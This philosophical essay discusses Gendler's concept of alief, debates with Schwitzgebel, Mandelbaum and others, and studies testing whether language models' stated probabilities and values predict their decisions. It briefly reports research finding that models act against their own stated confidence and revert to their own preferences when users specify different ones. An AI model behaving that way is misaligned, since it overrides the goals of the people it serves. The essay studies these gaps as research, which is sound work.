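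Another pair of Rozin's experiments helps to separate alief from both belief and imagination. In the first, participants watched sugar go into two bottles, then chose which to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide, although they knew this was foolish. They might have been imagining that it held poison, but that would not easily explain the follow-up study, in which one label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison". The experimenter mixed sugar from each bottle into a separate cup of Kool-Aid, and participants were still considerably reluctant to drink the one made with sugar from that bottle, though the effect was somewhat weaker than before.

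The label in the follow-up stated that there was no cyanide in the cup, so nothing invited people to believe or imagine that there was. Gendler's explanation is that the word "cyanide" activates the same associations whether or not "not" comes before it. A person may know, and even be thinking at that moment, that "not poison" and "safe to consume" apply to the same substances, yet still react differently to the two phrases. Belief and imagination are not supposed to depend on wording in that way once the person has noticed that the phrases are equivalent. Gregory Currie, who holds that imagination can move people to act, later joined Anna Ichino in rejecting alief as the explanation of Gendler's cases. But an explanation based on imagination would have to account for why people who read that there is no poison imagine that there is some.

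Gendler also relies on studies of priming, in which exposure to certain words or images affects what people do next. In a study by John Bargh and colleagues, participants made sentences out of scrambled words. Those whose words included "wrinkle", "bingo" and "retired" afterwards walked more slowly to the elevator than those given neutral words. Gendler suggests that they alieved something like "Old. Tired." She wrote in 2008 that hundreds of studies had established the basic phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt, which now looks too confident. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking study with automatic timing and found no slowing. The glass floor, the disgust studies and the wallet are safer evidence for alief.

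### Do habits answer to evidence?

Gendler's contrast depends on the claim that belief responds to evidence while alief responds to habit and association. Schwitzgebel thinks she exaggerates the difference. A single piece of information can apparently change an automatic response. When he starts parking in a new lot, he soon heads there automatically when he leaves his office, sometimes from the first day. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", will soon react to it differently.

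Gendler could reply that the person has acquired a new belief, which now controls what he does, and that he never had a strong alief that conflicted with it. That may be true of the parking lot. But if we count every automatic response that adjusts quickly as a product of belief, it becomes true by definition that aliefs don't respond to evidence. Schwitzgebel has a similar complaint about the word "arational", which Gendler regularly applies to automatic and associative responses, because whether those responses are insensitive to reasons is the question at issue.

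The Skywalk is a better case for Gendler. Suppose a visitor trembles on the glass even though she is sure it will hold. Seeing the results of the load tests doesn't help, but if she crosses every day for a month, she will probably stop trembling. Gendler mentions this possibility in a footnote and takes it to be a way of changing an alief by building new associations. Thirty safe crossings give her almost no new evidence that the walkway is safe, because she was already certain of it. Yet her fear may fade a great deal, as we would expect if repetition, not evidence, was changing her reaction.

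Juliet's case is harder to use as a test. Schwitzgebel expects that her bias would eventually change if she met enough brilliant black people, but such meetings provide both evidence and repetition, so a change in her bias wouldn't show which one caused it. To separate them, we would have to give some people the evidence in one convincing summary and let others come across the same evidence bit by bit. Juliet has in effect already had the summary, since she has studied the research carefully, and her reactions to students stayed largely the same. That favors Gendler, although Juliet is imaginary and Schwitzgebel invented her with those reactions.

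Nagel discusses an experiment in which Antoine Bechara and colleagues gave participants $2,000 in play money and had them draw cards from four decks. Two decks paid well at first but lost money overall because of large penalties, while the other two paid less but gained money overall. Participants soon began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. They also started to prefer the good decks before they could report any knowledge or feeling about which were better. Most couldn't explain their preference until about the eightieth card. On this interpretation, their automatic responses reflected the facts sooner than what they said did.

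Tiago Maia and James McClelland argue that Bechara's questions were too crude to detect knowledge that the participants could have reported earlier. But they don't think a person has to bring this knowledge to mind to choose well. So the experiment may not show that automatic reactions adjust to evidence before opinions do, but it does count against the idea that only reflective judgment adjusts to evidence. As Nagel notes, Gendler could call the early gut reactions beliefs, because they came from evidence. Belief would then include states that the person hasn't endorsed on reflection, which fits poorly with the rest of Gendler's account.

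What people say they believe can also change for reasons unrelated to the truth. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, participants spent an hour on tedious tasks with spools and pegs. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. When interviewed later, those paid $1 were more enthusiastic about the tasks than those paid $20, though they had no new information about them. The usual explanation is that a dollar wasn't enough to justify saying something false, so they came to think it was partly true. Bertram Gawronski and Fritz Strack later used the same kind of procedure and also measured automatic attitudes. A small payment changed the views people expressed but not their automatic attitudes.

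Michael Olson and Russell Fazio (2006) produced the opposite result. White American participants watched a long stream of words and images in what they thought was a study of attention. The researchers had hidden in it many pairings of black people with positive words and images, and of white people with negative ones. Participants could not say afterwards which pairings they had seen, but on an indirect test of bias they no longer had the usual difficulty recognizing positive words after seeing a black face. The effect was still there two days later, but their answers to questionnaires about race did not differ from a comparison group's.

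Nagel concludes that both kinds of attitude respond to evidence, though to somewhat different kinds. This seems to overstate how well the automatic kind responds to evidence. The experimenters chose the pairings, which gave nobody a reason to think better or worse of anyone, so a state that changes in response to them is tracking what occurs together and not what is true. Gendler's contrast therefore usually holds, in that argument tends to change what people say and repetition tends to change how they react. But both tendencies have too many exceptions for us to define belief as the state that follows the evidence.

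### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum (2013) asks in *Against Alief* what kind of content an alief has. Propositional content, such as the thought that this bottle contains cyanide, can be true or false and can serve as a premise in an argument. Associative content merely links ideas, as when "salt" makes somebody think of "pepper", and the link is neither true nor false. Gendler allows that the representation in an alief may or may not be propositional, and Mandelbaum argues that both options create problems for her account.

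Mandelbaum first considers the possibility that aliefs have propositional content. If they do, he says, nothing on Gendler's list of their properties distinguishes them from beliefs. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed will be afraid and ready to run. Beliefs can also be unconscious, be activated by something in the surroundings, and exist as dispositions when inactive. Even the concept of a penguin alone seems to evoke a little warmth and make people quicker to recognize the word. Mandelbaum cites research suggesting that every concept carries a slight positive or negative feeling, which would help explain how people pick a coffee mug in the morning without deliberating, though he admits the evidence is thin.

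Mandelbaum argues that aliefs couldn't explain people's behavior if they were only associations. Gendler describes the alief in the first label experiment as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid", which doesn't specify what to avoid. The participant is reluctant to drink from one glass and not the other, so something has to connect the danger to that glass. Adding a mental picture of the bottle wouldn't help, because it would only be another item in the series. A person who has the single thought "sexy wildebeest" is different from a person who thinks "sexy" and then happens to think "wildebeest", and we could predict much more about the first person. Mandelbaum also argues that an alief must be able to combine with other thoughts in inference, which mere associations can't do.

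A defender of alief might answer that perception makes the connection. A man who touches a hot stove pulls his hand away from it without needing to think that it is hot. Likewise, the participant may be drawing back from whatever is in front of her when the fear arises. The label experiments give Mandelbaum some support, because the label was on the bottle but people hesitated over a cup, as they would if they were keeping track of where the sugar had gone. But in the follow-up study each cup stood directly in front of its bottle, so nearness to the label may have been enough to make people hesitate. Moving the cups to another table could test this.

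The label that read "not sodium cyanide" is a problem for the other half of the dilemma. Mandelbaum suspects that ordinary beliefs explain such behavior, and that people therefore hold unconscious beliefs that contradict their conscious ones. He would then have to explain how someone comes to believe that there is cyanide in a cup by reading that there isn't. An association can explain the reaction, because the word "cyanide" appears on the label with or without the "not".

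The first half of Mandelbaum's argument shows that aliefs and beliefs could have the same content and the same sorts of effects, but they might still differ in how they change and how they lead to action. Mandelbaum ends by suggesting that Gendler's supporters could base a stronger notion of alief on the role the state plays in the mind. Neil Levy proposes that the attitudes behind implicit bias are "patchy endorsements", which have propositional content, respond to some evidence and take part in some inferences, but too unevenly to count as beliefs. This fits the mixed results of the experiments better than a clean division between alief and belief would. It is also close to Schwitzgebel's position, except that Levy is describing one state inside the person and Schwitzgebel is describing the person as a whole.

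### Could beliefs and desires explain the same conduct?

Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary attitudes such as beliefs and desires are enough to explain many of Gendler's cases. The fudge is probably the easiest to explain this way. A person can believe that the fudge is clean but expect to feel sick while eating it, and her preference not to feel sick gives her a good reason to decline. Nagel mentions a related possibility, that the desires for safety and cleanliness are so strong and inflexible that the mere appearance of danger or dirt triggers them.

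Gendler's search for her wallet is harder to explain. She wanted to put the money somewhere safe, but this desire would lead her to search her bag for the wallet only if she believed it was there, and she had just said it wasn't. We could suppose, as Mandelbaum would, that she believed both that it was there and that it wasn't, or we could say that handling cash triggered a familiar movement, which assumes less.

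Glüer and Wikforss argue that if the state that explains someone's conduct is very different from a belief, neither the explanation nor the conduct looks intentional any longer. This is no problem for Gendler's account of trembling, since nobody trembles for a reason. But she had a reason for searching her bag, which was to put the money away. Perhaps a belief and a desire explain why she was putting the money away, while an alief explains why she reached for a wallet. Juliet's grading is harder to divide up this way, because the bias seems to affect her judgment at each step as she reads the essay, weighs it and chooses a mark.

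Alief also doesn't explain fear of spiders. People with a phobia of spiders are as likely as anyone to call the fear irrational, yet they will refuse an attractive snack if a spider has touched its sealed wrapper. If alief explained the refusal, we would expect phobic people to have stronger automatic reactions to spiders than others do. But Peter de Jong and colleagues, whose 2003 study Nagel describes, found no significant difference between the two groups on several indirect measures. Most people seem to associate spiders with bad things. According to de Jong and colleagues, people without the phobia can override the association, while those with it either can't or don't try.

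So two people may have the same alief and behave differently. Gendler can accept this, because she describes alief as only one of several influences on behavior, but she then needs to explain when people act on a belief and when on an alief. Nagel says this is a hard question that Gendler has left largely open. A colleague with the same automatic reactions as Juliet might grade fairly because she reads the essays without names, or because she has more time. One large review that Nagel cites found that indirect measures of attitude predict behavior mainly when people have little opportunity or motivation to control what they do.

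Albahari (2014) takes a position between Gendler and her critics. She accepts that alief is real but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. She also thinks we should decide case by case what a person believes. Someone with a phobia of heights who steps onto a glass platform may need a different description from a visitor who only hesitates. This seems right, and it suggests that we shouldn't infer from the Skywalk that Juliet's bias is an alief, since her bias, unlike the visitor's fear, affects what she concludes about people.

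### How could we recognize an alief?

Despite these disputes, most of Gendler's examples have some features in common that we can look for without first deciding whether alief is a separate kind of state:

- A cue sets off the reaction automatically, whether or not the person wants it to.
- Argument and information do little to change it, even when the person accepts them.
- It usually comes with a feeling, such as fear or disgust.
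- Repeated experience can weaken or reverse it.

Nobody seems to have applied alief to language models in any detail. One obstacle is that Gendler defines alief as occurring in the brain of a conscious subject, and nobody has shown that a language model is conscious. But she allows that some aliefs may have no obvious emotional part, or no clear readiness to move, and Nagel treats feeling as common in alief but not essential. A researcher could therefore ask whether a model shows the rest of the pattern and leave open whether it has aliefs in Gendler's sense.

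Rozin's labels suggest a way to test for the first feature. A researcher could have a model choose between two descriptions of the same product, one calling it "safe to eat" and the other "not poisonous", and also ask it whether the two mean the same thing about safety. If the model said that they did but still regularly avoided the second, the wording would be affecting its choices despite its stated view. She would need many such pairs, because "not poisonous" is an odd thing to write on food and might reasonably make a buyer suspicious. She could also compare the model's immediate choices with those it makes after a chain of thought, since reflection sometimes allows people to override an automatic reaction.

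To test for the second feature, she would put the relevant fact or argument into the model's context, check that the model could restate it and agreed with it, and see whether its choice changed. Without that check, an unchanged choice might show only that the model disagreed with the argument or didn't understand it. Even with the check, an unchanged choice wouldn't be enough by itself, since people also hold on to their considered opinions after hearing good arguments against them.

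Repetition is harder to translate to AI models. A researcher can supply many examples within one conversation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or train the model further on those examples, which changes the weights. Further training is closer to forming a habit, because its effects carry over to conversations without the examples. The most informative comparison would be between a plain statement of a fact and many cases that illustrate it. If the statement changed only what the model said, and training on the cases changed what it chose, the model would resemble the visitor who learns nothing new from the engineer but gets used to the glass.

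Feeling is the one feature she couldn't test this way. A model can call something disgusting because people did so in the text it learned from, so its use of the word is poor evidence that it feels disgust.

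## Do models' statements predict their decisions at all?

If a colleague of Juliet's graded essays by rolling dice, some of the marks would clash with the colleague's egalitarian opinions, but nobody would wonder whether she secretly believes something else. People do wonder this about Juliet, because her marks depart from her opinions in the same direction term after term. Language models can also produce a mismatch by chance, since they usually pick each token partly at random and may answer the same question differently on two runs. A mismatch is a split, rather than noise, only if the model's statements and decisions each follow a stable pattern and the two patterns disagree.

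Suppose an experimenter asks three imaginary models how likely each of four patients is to have kidney disease, and all three give the same probabilities. She then tells them, in many separate conversations, to recommend a screening test whenever the probability is at least 33 percent. The table shows how often each model recommends the test.

| Stated probability of disease | 5% | 20% | 45% | 80% |
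|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Split model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Noisy model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On a single run, the split model and the noisy model might both decline to screen the patient with a 45 percent risk, and an observer could not tell them apart. Over many runs the observer could, because the split model's stated probabilities predict very well whom it will screen, once we know that its real cutoff is higher than the one it was given, while the noisy model's probabilities don't predict its decisions at all.

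Testing whether a model's statements predict its decisions takes repeated trials and decisions that are separate from the statements. Most tests of a model's confidence lack separate decisions. Researchers ask a question, ask how sure the model is, and check whether the answer is right. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that the answer and the stated belief come through the same channel, so there is no independent action to compare with the statement. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes experiments that meet both requirements. Researchers recorded a model's estimate of a situation and its choice of how much risk to take, and reset its memory between trials. Similar estimates mostly led to the same choice or a neighboring one, a consistency that is necessary for attributing a risk attitude to the model.

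### One number behind sixteen outputs

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder ask whether a single number, which they call a latent belief, can predict what a model will say and decide about a case. They infer this number from some of the model's outputs and use it to predict the others.

The study tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile (age, weight, blood pressure history and so on) from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them are werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which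 of two groups of participants had the higher average result. The models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and included DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for every case, each with a separate prompt. Three were reports of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice among five probability ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote against the player. All but one of the decision prompts also included a probability threshold, how bad each of the two possible errors would be, or the terms of a bet.

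Let z be the latent belief, a number between 0 and 1. The method assumes that the probability a model states varies around z and equals z on average. For each yes-or-no decision j, it assumes that

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model answers yes, and Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) is the probability of a yes given the latent belief z. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half. αⱼ measures the model's general tendency to answer yes to that question, and βⱼ measures how sharply its answer depends on z. For example, if α is 2.2 and β is 2 for the decision to screen, the model screens about 10 percent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.25, and 90 percent of the time when z is 0.5. A larger β makes the change more abrupt, until the model in effect acts on a fixed threshold.

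Because β must be positive, a higher latent belief always makes a yes more likely. The test would be uninformative without a restriction like this, because one number with enough decimal places could encode any set of 16 answers.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for every decision from one set of cases, then tested predictions on cases they had held back. They inferred z from a model's three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and they also did the reverse. They scored the predictions partly by concordance, which is how often the predictions rank two patients in the right order when the model would screen one and not the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in those models' outputs. Predictions for weaker models were much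 less accurate. Those models' decisions still tended to move in the right direction as z rose, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

The formula's predictions for the strongest models stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted it in two domains and applied it to the third, or fitted it to two wordings of a decision and applied it to another. Its predictions for weaker models became considerably less accurate.

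An observer usually has one statement from a model rather than 16 outputs, so it matters how well a single answer predicts the model's decision. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the full method's predictive performance, measured as concordance above 0.5. If the full method scored 0.90, for instance, the stated probability alone would score more than 0.86. So in these domains, what the best models say about a case is a good guide to what they will decide.

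### A predictable model can still contradict itself

The split model in the table ignores the cutoff it was given, but it would still score perfectly on concordance. It screens only the patient with the highest stated probability, so its statements rank the patients correctly. The formula allows this because it estimates a separate α and β for each decision and doesn't require the resulting cutoff to be correct. High concordance is therefore evidence against noise, but it doesn't rule out a split.

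Suppose a model puts the chance of kidney disease at 60 percent, and an experimenter offers it a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Accepting has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, and declining is worth nothing. Accepting is the better choice on average at any probability above one third. If the model always refuses below 70 percent, its stated probabilities predict its refusals very well, but each refusal between 34 and 70 percent is inconsistent with the probability it stated, at least if it is trying to win points.

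Smolin and Wilder checked for this by calculating the cutoff a model actually used in each kind of decision. They matched the prompts so that a bet at 2 to 1, an instruction to screen at 33.3 percent or more, and an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test should all lead to the same choices. They did the same for cutoffs of 20, 10 and 5 percent. Of the three models whose cutoffs they display, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed ones, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. The strongest models showed hardly any such difference.

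A model can refuse a good bet without contradicting itself. A cautious person may dislike losing 1 point more than she likes winning 2, and the model is asked whether it would recommend the bet but isn't told to maximize its expected score. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether such refusals are rational. The model's goals may also differ from the ones it was given. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites other research that found models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. A model like that could state its probabilities accurately and still make the wrong decision by the user's standards.

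In another kind of split, statements depend on one thing and decisions on another. Juliet's contributions to debates depend on the research she has read, while the grades she gives depend partly on a stereotype. Smolin and Wilder looked for something like this by adding a second latent number, which could affect the decisions but not the stated probability. Adding it barely changed the accuracy of the predictions for any of the nine models, which is fairly good evidence that this kind of split wasn't happening on a large scale in these domains. But there is no obvious reason for a model's statements and decisions about Werewolf to diverge in this way, so the result is little evidence about whether they do when race or sex is involved.

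### Betting against one's own forecast

Other researchers have found much larger gaps. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. For each of 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, they asked each model how likely the event was. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market's odds and $100 of imaginary money, and told it to form its own estimate and bet accordingly.

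If a model puts the chance of an event at 70 percent and the market puts it at 50, the model should bet on yes. Across all conditions, models bet on the side their own confidence favored at most 79 percent of the time, and some, including the GPT models, picked the wrong side more often than not. Trouble with arithmetic doesn't explain this for the better models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet every time when Pal and colleagues offered them the same sort of bet on a fair coin that the market had mispriced.

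The bets were also consistent with one another. Each model bet once with the goal of maximizing its expected money and once with a goal that favors smaller stakes, and the directions of its bets in the two conditions had a correlation of about 90 percent. We would expect this pattern from a split in which the decisions agree with one another but disagree with the statements.

However, the models saw the market odds only when they bet. A forecast from many people is evidence, so a sensible model might revise its estimate after seeing one. That would explain a smaller bet better than a bet on the wrong side. A model that starts at 30 percent and learns that the market is at 45 might move to 38, but it should still bet on no. Some reversals could also happen because the model's estimate was so close to the market's that a trivial change switched its side. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues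 print illustrates the betting rule only with a bet on yes, which might have tilted the models toward yes. Running the experiment again with the opposite example would show whether it did.

In their next experiment, Pal and colleagues asked 400 trivia questions and measured how confident the models were in their answers. They then asked the questions again and offered a search tool that always gave the correct answer, to be used only if the model was unsure. They scored whether each model searched less often as its confidence rose, from +1 (always less often) to −1 (always more often), without assuming a correct level of confidence for searching. Most scores were positive but well short of 1, and a few were close to 0.

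The researchers also told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should keep its high-confidence answers more often than its low-confidence ones. On the same scale, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more capable on most tasks, averaged only 0.44.

These scores depend heavily on how the experimenters measure confidence. In one method, they ask the model whether its answer is true and read off the probability it gives to "true" as its next token. In another, they have the model answer the question 100 times and count how often it gives the same answer. For Llama's answers to one set of factual questions, repeated answering gave a consistency score of 0.64, which indicates sensible behavior. The token method gave −0.89, which indicates that Llama did nearly the opposite of what it should have done,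 even though both calculations used the same reactions to the challenges.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for their results and think both are partly true. The methods may fail to capture whatever confidence the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence that carries over from one setting to another. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the events it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. The average correlation between calibration and consistency across the experiments was only 0.17, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that can often state their uncertainty accurately. Even when mistakes carried severe penalties, the models acted as if there were almost no penalty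 for being wrong.

### Do models know more than their numbers report?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised tests that don't require any assumption about what a model wants. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 20 percent might reasonably treat or wait, depending on how she weighs the two possible mistakes. But if the 20 percent reflects everything she knows about whether the patient is ill, her decision shouldn't provide any more information about that. If, among the patients she rates at 20 percent, the ones she treats turn out to be ill twice as often as the others, she must have noticed something that affected her decision but that she left out of her estimate.

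Yamin and colleagues applied this test to GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They used 200 cases for each task and repeated each query five times. They asked the model for a probability in one prompt and, in a separate context, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or decline to decide.

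All 16 combinations of model and task failed, because the model's decision always added some information about the patient's actual condition beyond what its stated probability gave. Taking the decision into account reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15 percent on average for Llama and by about 5 or 6 percent for the other three models. For two of those three, the margin of error included zero.

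A second test was whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the result was compatible with a consistent shift but didn't establish one, and Llama's decisions about fever moved in the wrong direction at some point. So the stated probabilities were usually somewhat related to the decisions but didn't fully account for them.

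This can be reconciled with Smolin and Wilder's results. In their model, a stated probability and a decision are each a slightly noisy reading of z, so the two together contain more information than either alone. For example, a model might say "20 percent" for one patient when its latent belief is 0.25 and for another when it is 0.15. It will be more likely to diagnose the first patient, and the diagnosis will then provide information that the stated probability didn't. Rounding has the same effect. A model could therefore fail Yamin and colleagues' test even if its statements and decisions don't conflict. When Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the test with z in place of the single stated probability, the leftover information was small for the most capable models, below 5 percent by their measure. But this version was easier to pass, because they had inferred z from all of a model's outputs,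 including the decision being tested.

### Stated values and the choices that go with them

A probability and a payoff together favor a particular choice, whereas a value such as benevolence is compatible with many. Researchers who compare models' stated values with their choices find only a loose connection.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and a group of American adults the same two tasks. They recruited 55 people and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. The first task was a standard questionnaire that measures ten values, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. Participants read 40 short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. The second task used posts from people seeking advice on Reddit. In one, a mother is upset that her ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to his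 new girlfriend's house to play on a bouncy castle, without first having the discussion they had agreed on. Each of the four possible responses represents a different value. One is to insist on being consulted in future, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify the agreement.

The correlation between the values that the models claimed and the values behind their choices was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. Both figures are low, and both are very uncertain because each rests on just ten values. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.32 across ten points is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the difference between models and people means little. The human figure also appears to compare the group's average ratings with its average choices, so it doesn't show how many of the 47 people were like Juliet, because one person's inconsistencies could cancel out another's.

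The models' choices were consistent. When Huang and colleagues reworded the prompts five times, how often models chose each value varied by only 2.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for the questionnaire scores. All ten models made nearly identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or higher between every pair, and the average human choices matched the models' just as closely. This uniformity suggests that the available responses explain much of the result. If the response that stands for benevolence is usually good advice and the one that stands for power is usually bad advice, most advisers will choose alike, whatever their own values are. For example, someone who cares a great deal about achievement may still tell the mother to arrange a meeting.

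Rakshit, Zhang and Shen's *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this problem by asking about values in the particular situation. They assembled 4,941 requests for advice by drawing on six existing dialogue collections and having GPT-4o write reworded versions. For each request, a model first said whether advice to this person should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of the same ten values. In a separate task, it wrote the advice, and another language model identified which values the advice encouraged or discouraged. GPT-4o answered the full set, while Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B answered about a tenth of it.

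Agreement between the models' stated values and their advice ranged from 0.44 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels would score about 0.30. When the models wrote out four steps of reasoning before giving advice, three of the four models scored lower, and Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.48 to 0.50.

Even a perfectly consistent model would have scored well below 1. The model that labeled the advice often disagreed with human annotators (its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance). Rakshit and colleagues also counted a value as neutral if the advice didn't mention it. If a model says that the advice should encourage six values and then writes a short, sensible reply that touches on two, the other four count as mismatches, though leaving a value out of a short reply is hardly acting against it. This scoring rule may partly explain why GPT-4o scored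 close to chance on benevolence and self-direction, which it often endorsed.

### Do the studies disagree?

The findings look contradictory partly because researchers score differently whether models act on what they say. In their main result, Smolin and Wilder test whether a model's statements predict its decisions, and they let each decision have its own cutoff. Pal and colleagues compare each bet with the one that the model's stated probability calls for. A model with a stable but mistaken cutoff would do well in the first study and badly in the second.

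The tasks differ as well. Smolin and Wilder's prompts keep the facts of the case the same and change only the question. Pal and colleagues add something new when the model has to act, such as market odds, a search tool or a user who objects. Each addition gives the model another reason to act a certain way, and models may give too much weight to the user's objection in particular. A person who is sure of a date may also back down when somebody firmly contradicts her. The gap between her confidence and her conduct would be real, but social pressure would have caused it.

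Model strength probably matters too. Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are more recent than any that Pal and colleagues tested, and consistency rose with capability across their nine models. Yamin and colleagues also found the largest discrepancies in Llama 4 Scout, the smallest of their models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was less consistent under challenge than GPT-4o mini, so greater capability doesn't guarantee consistency. The three studies of probabilities have no model in common, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the tasks. Giving Pal and colleagues' bets to GPT-5.6 Terra would test this directly.

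The value studies can't settle this, because stated values are tied to decisions much more loosely than stated probabilities are. Someone who assigns a 60 percent chance to an event and wants to win points can work out what to do with a 2-to-1 bet, but valuing tradition gives her little guidance on what to say about a bouncy castle. So the low scores for values and the high scores for probabilities could both be correct for the same model.

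Current evidence suggests that highly capable models' statements are consistent enough to be worth comparing with their decisions, at least when the statements concern the probability of a definite event. If such a model repeatedly decides against what it has stated, chance is an unlikely explanation. With a small model, the experimenter should first check how much its answers vary from run to run.

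### What prediction leaves open about belief

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior well enough by assuming that it does. Smolin and Wilder's results would give these philosophers considerable reason to think that language models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled the matter, and they note that a skeptic could accept all their findings and still deny that language models believe anything.

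A skeptic could point out that statements may predict decisions even if no internal state underlies both. Suppose two experienced doctors who have never met read the same 500 patient files. One writes down probabilities of kidney disease, and the other decides whom to screen. The first doctor's probabilities would predict the second doctor's decisions rather well, because both depend on the same facts about the patients. A language model might likewise work out the risk afresh for every prompt. Stronger models would then be more predictable simply because they read the files more accurately each time. However, Smolin and Wilder found in two models that a statement usually predicts a decision better when both follow the same passage of reasoning, which suggests that something more than the file connects them. It would also help to know whether one model's stated probabilities predict another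 model's decisions as well as they predict its own.

A superficialist like Schwitzgebel could reply that it doesn't matter whether the model stores its view or works it out each time, as long as it does so reliably. On his account of belief*, which sets consciousness aside, the model needs to state the claim consistently and use it when relevant. The best models come close to this for the risk of kidney disease. But the experiments cover only a small part of the cluster. Ryle's skater warns other people about the ice without being asked, and she draws further conclusions from its being thin. The models in these studies made single yes-or-no decisions when explicitly asked, with the relevant facts in front of them.

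Good average performance can also hide a gap between a model's statements and its decisions that affects only a few cases. Suppose 25 of the 500 patients belong to a minority group, and a model states accurate risks for them but screens them less often than other patients with the same risk. Its concordance would hardly fall, and an experimenter would discover the problem only by comparing patients from different groups who have the same stated risk.

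## Do models that reject stereotypes still apply them?

Schwitzgebel's imagined character Juliet argues for racial equality but underrates her black students. Psychologists have tried for decades to measure this kind of split in real people, most famously with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Researchers have recently written versions of the IAT for language models, and models that reject stereotypes when asked about them often get biased scores. Whether this makes them like Juliet depends partly on what a biased score means for a person, and psychologists disagree about that.

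### What the test measures in people

Someone taking an Implicit Association Test (IAT) sorts items into categories as fast as she can, using two keys. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a test about age. In some rounds, she presses one key for anything young or good and the other for anything elderly or bad. In other rounds, young shares a key with bad, and elderly with good. If she is slower in those rounds, researchers infer, without asking her opinion, that she associates good things more strongly with youth than with old age.

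IAT scores agree only loosely with what people say about themselves. *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, a paper by a critic of the test, lists correlations between scores and self-ratings: 0.31 for race, 0.63 for political orientation and 0.13 for self-esteem. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) We would expect the low figure for race if many people were like Juliet, but also if the test measured attitudes badly, so it matters whether the scores predict what people do.

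Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predict people's behavior only weakly. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) pooled 122 research reports on many topics and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and people's behavior, judgments or physiological reactions. Self-reports predicted these better overall, with a correlation of 0.361, but did worse than the IAT for racial discrimination, at 0.117 compared with 0.236. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.148 for the IAT on race, and concluded that the test "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom".

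Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, trace most of this difference to which results each team counted. Oswald's team included 33 correlations between race IATs and people's treatment or judgments of white people. These correlations averaged about zero, and the original researchers had either not reported them or not expected them to be positive. When Greenwald and colleagues applied the 2009 review's criteria to Oswald's data, the correlation for race rose to 0.204. They also argue that small effects matter to society when they affect many people, or the same person many times. That is a fair point, but the scores still don't help much in predicting how an individual will behave, since even a correlation of 0.236 means that they account for less than 6 percent of the variation in people's behavior.

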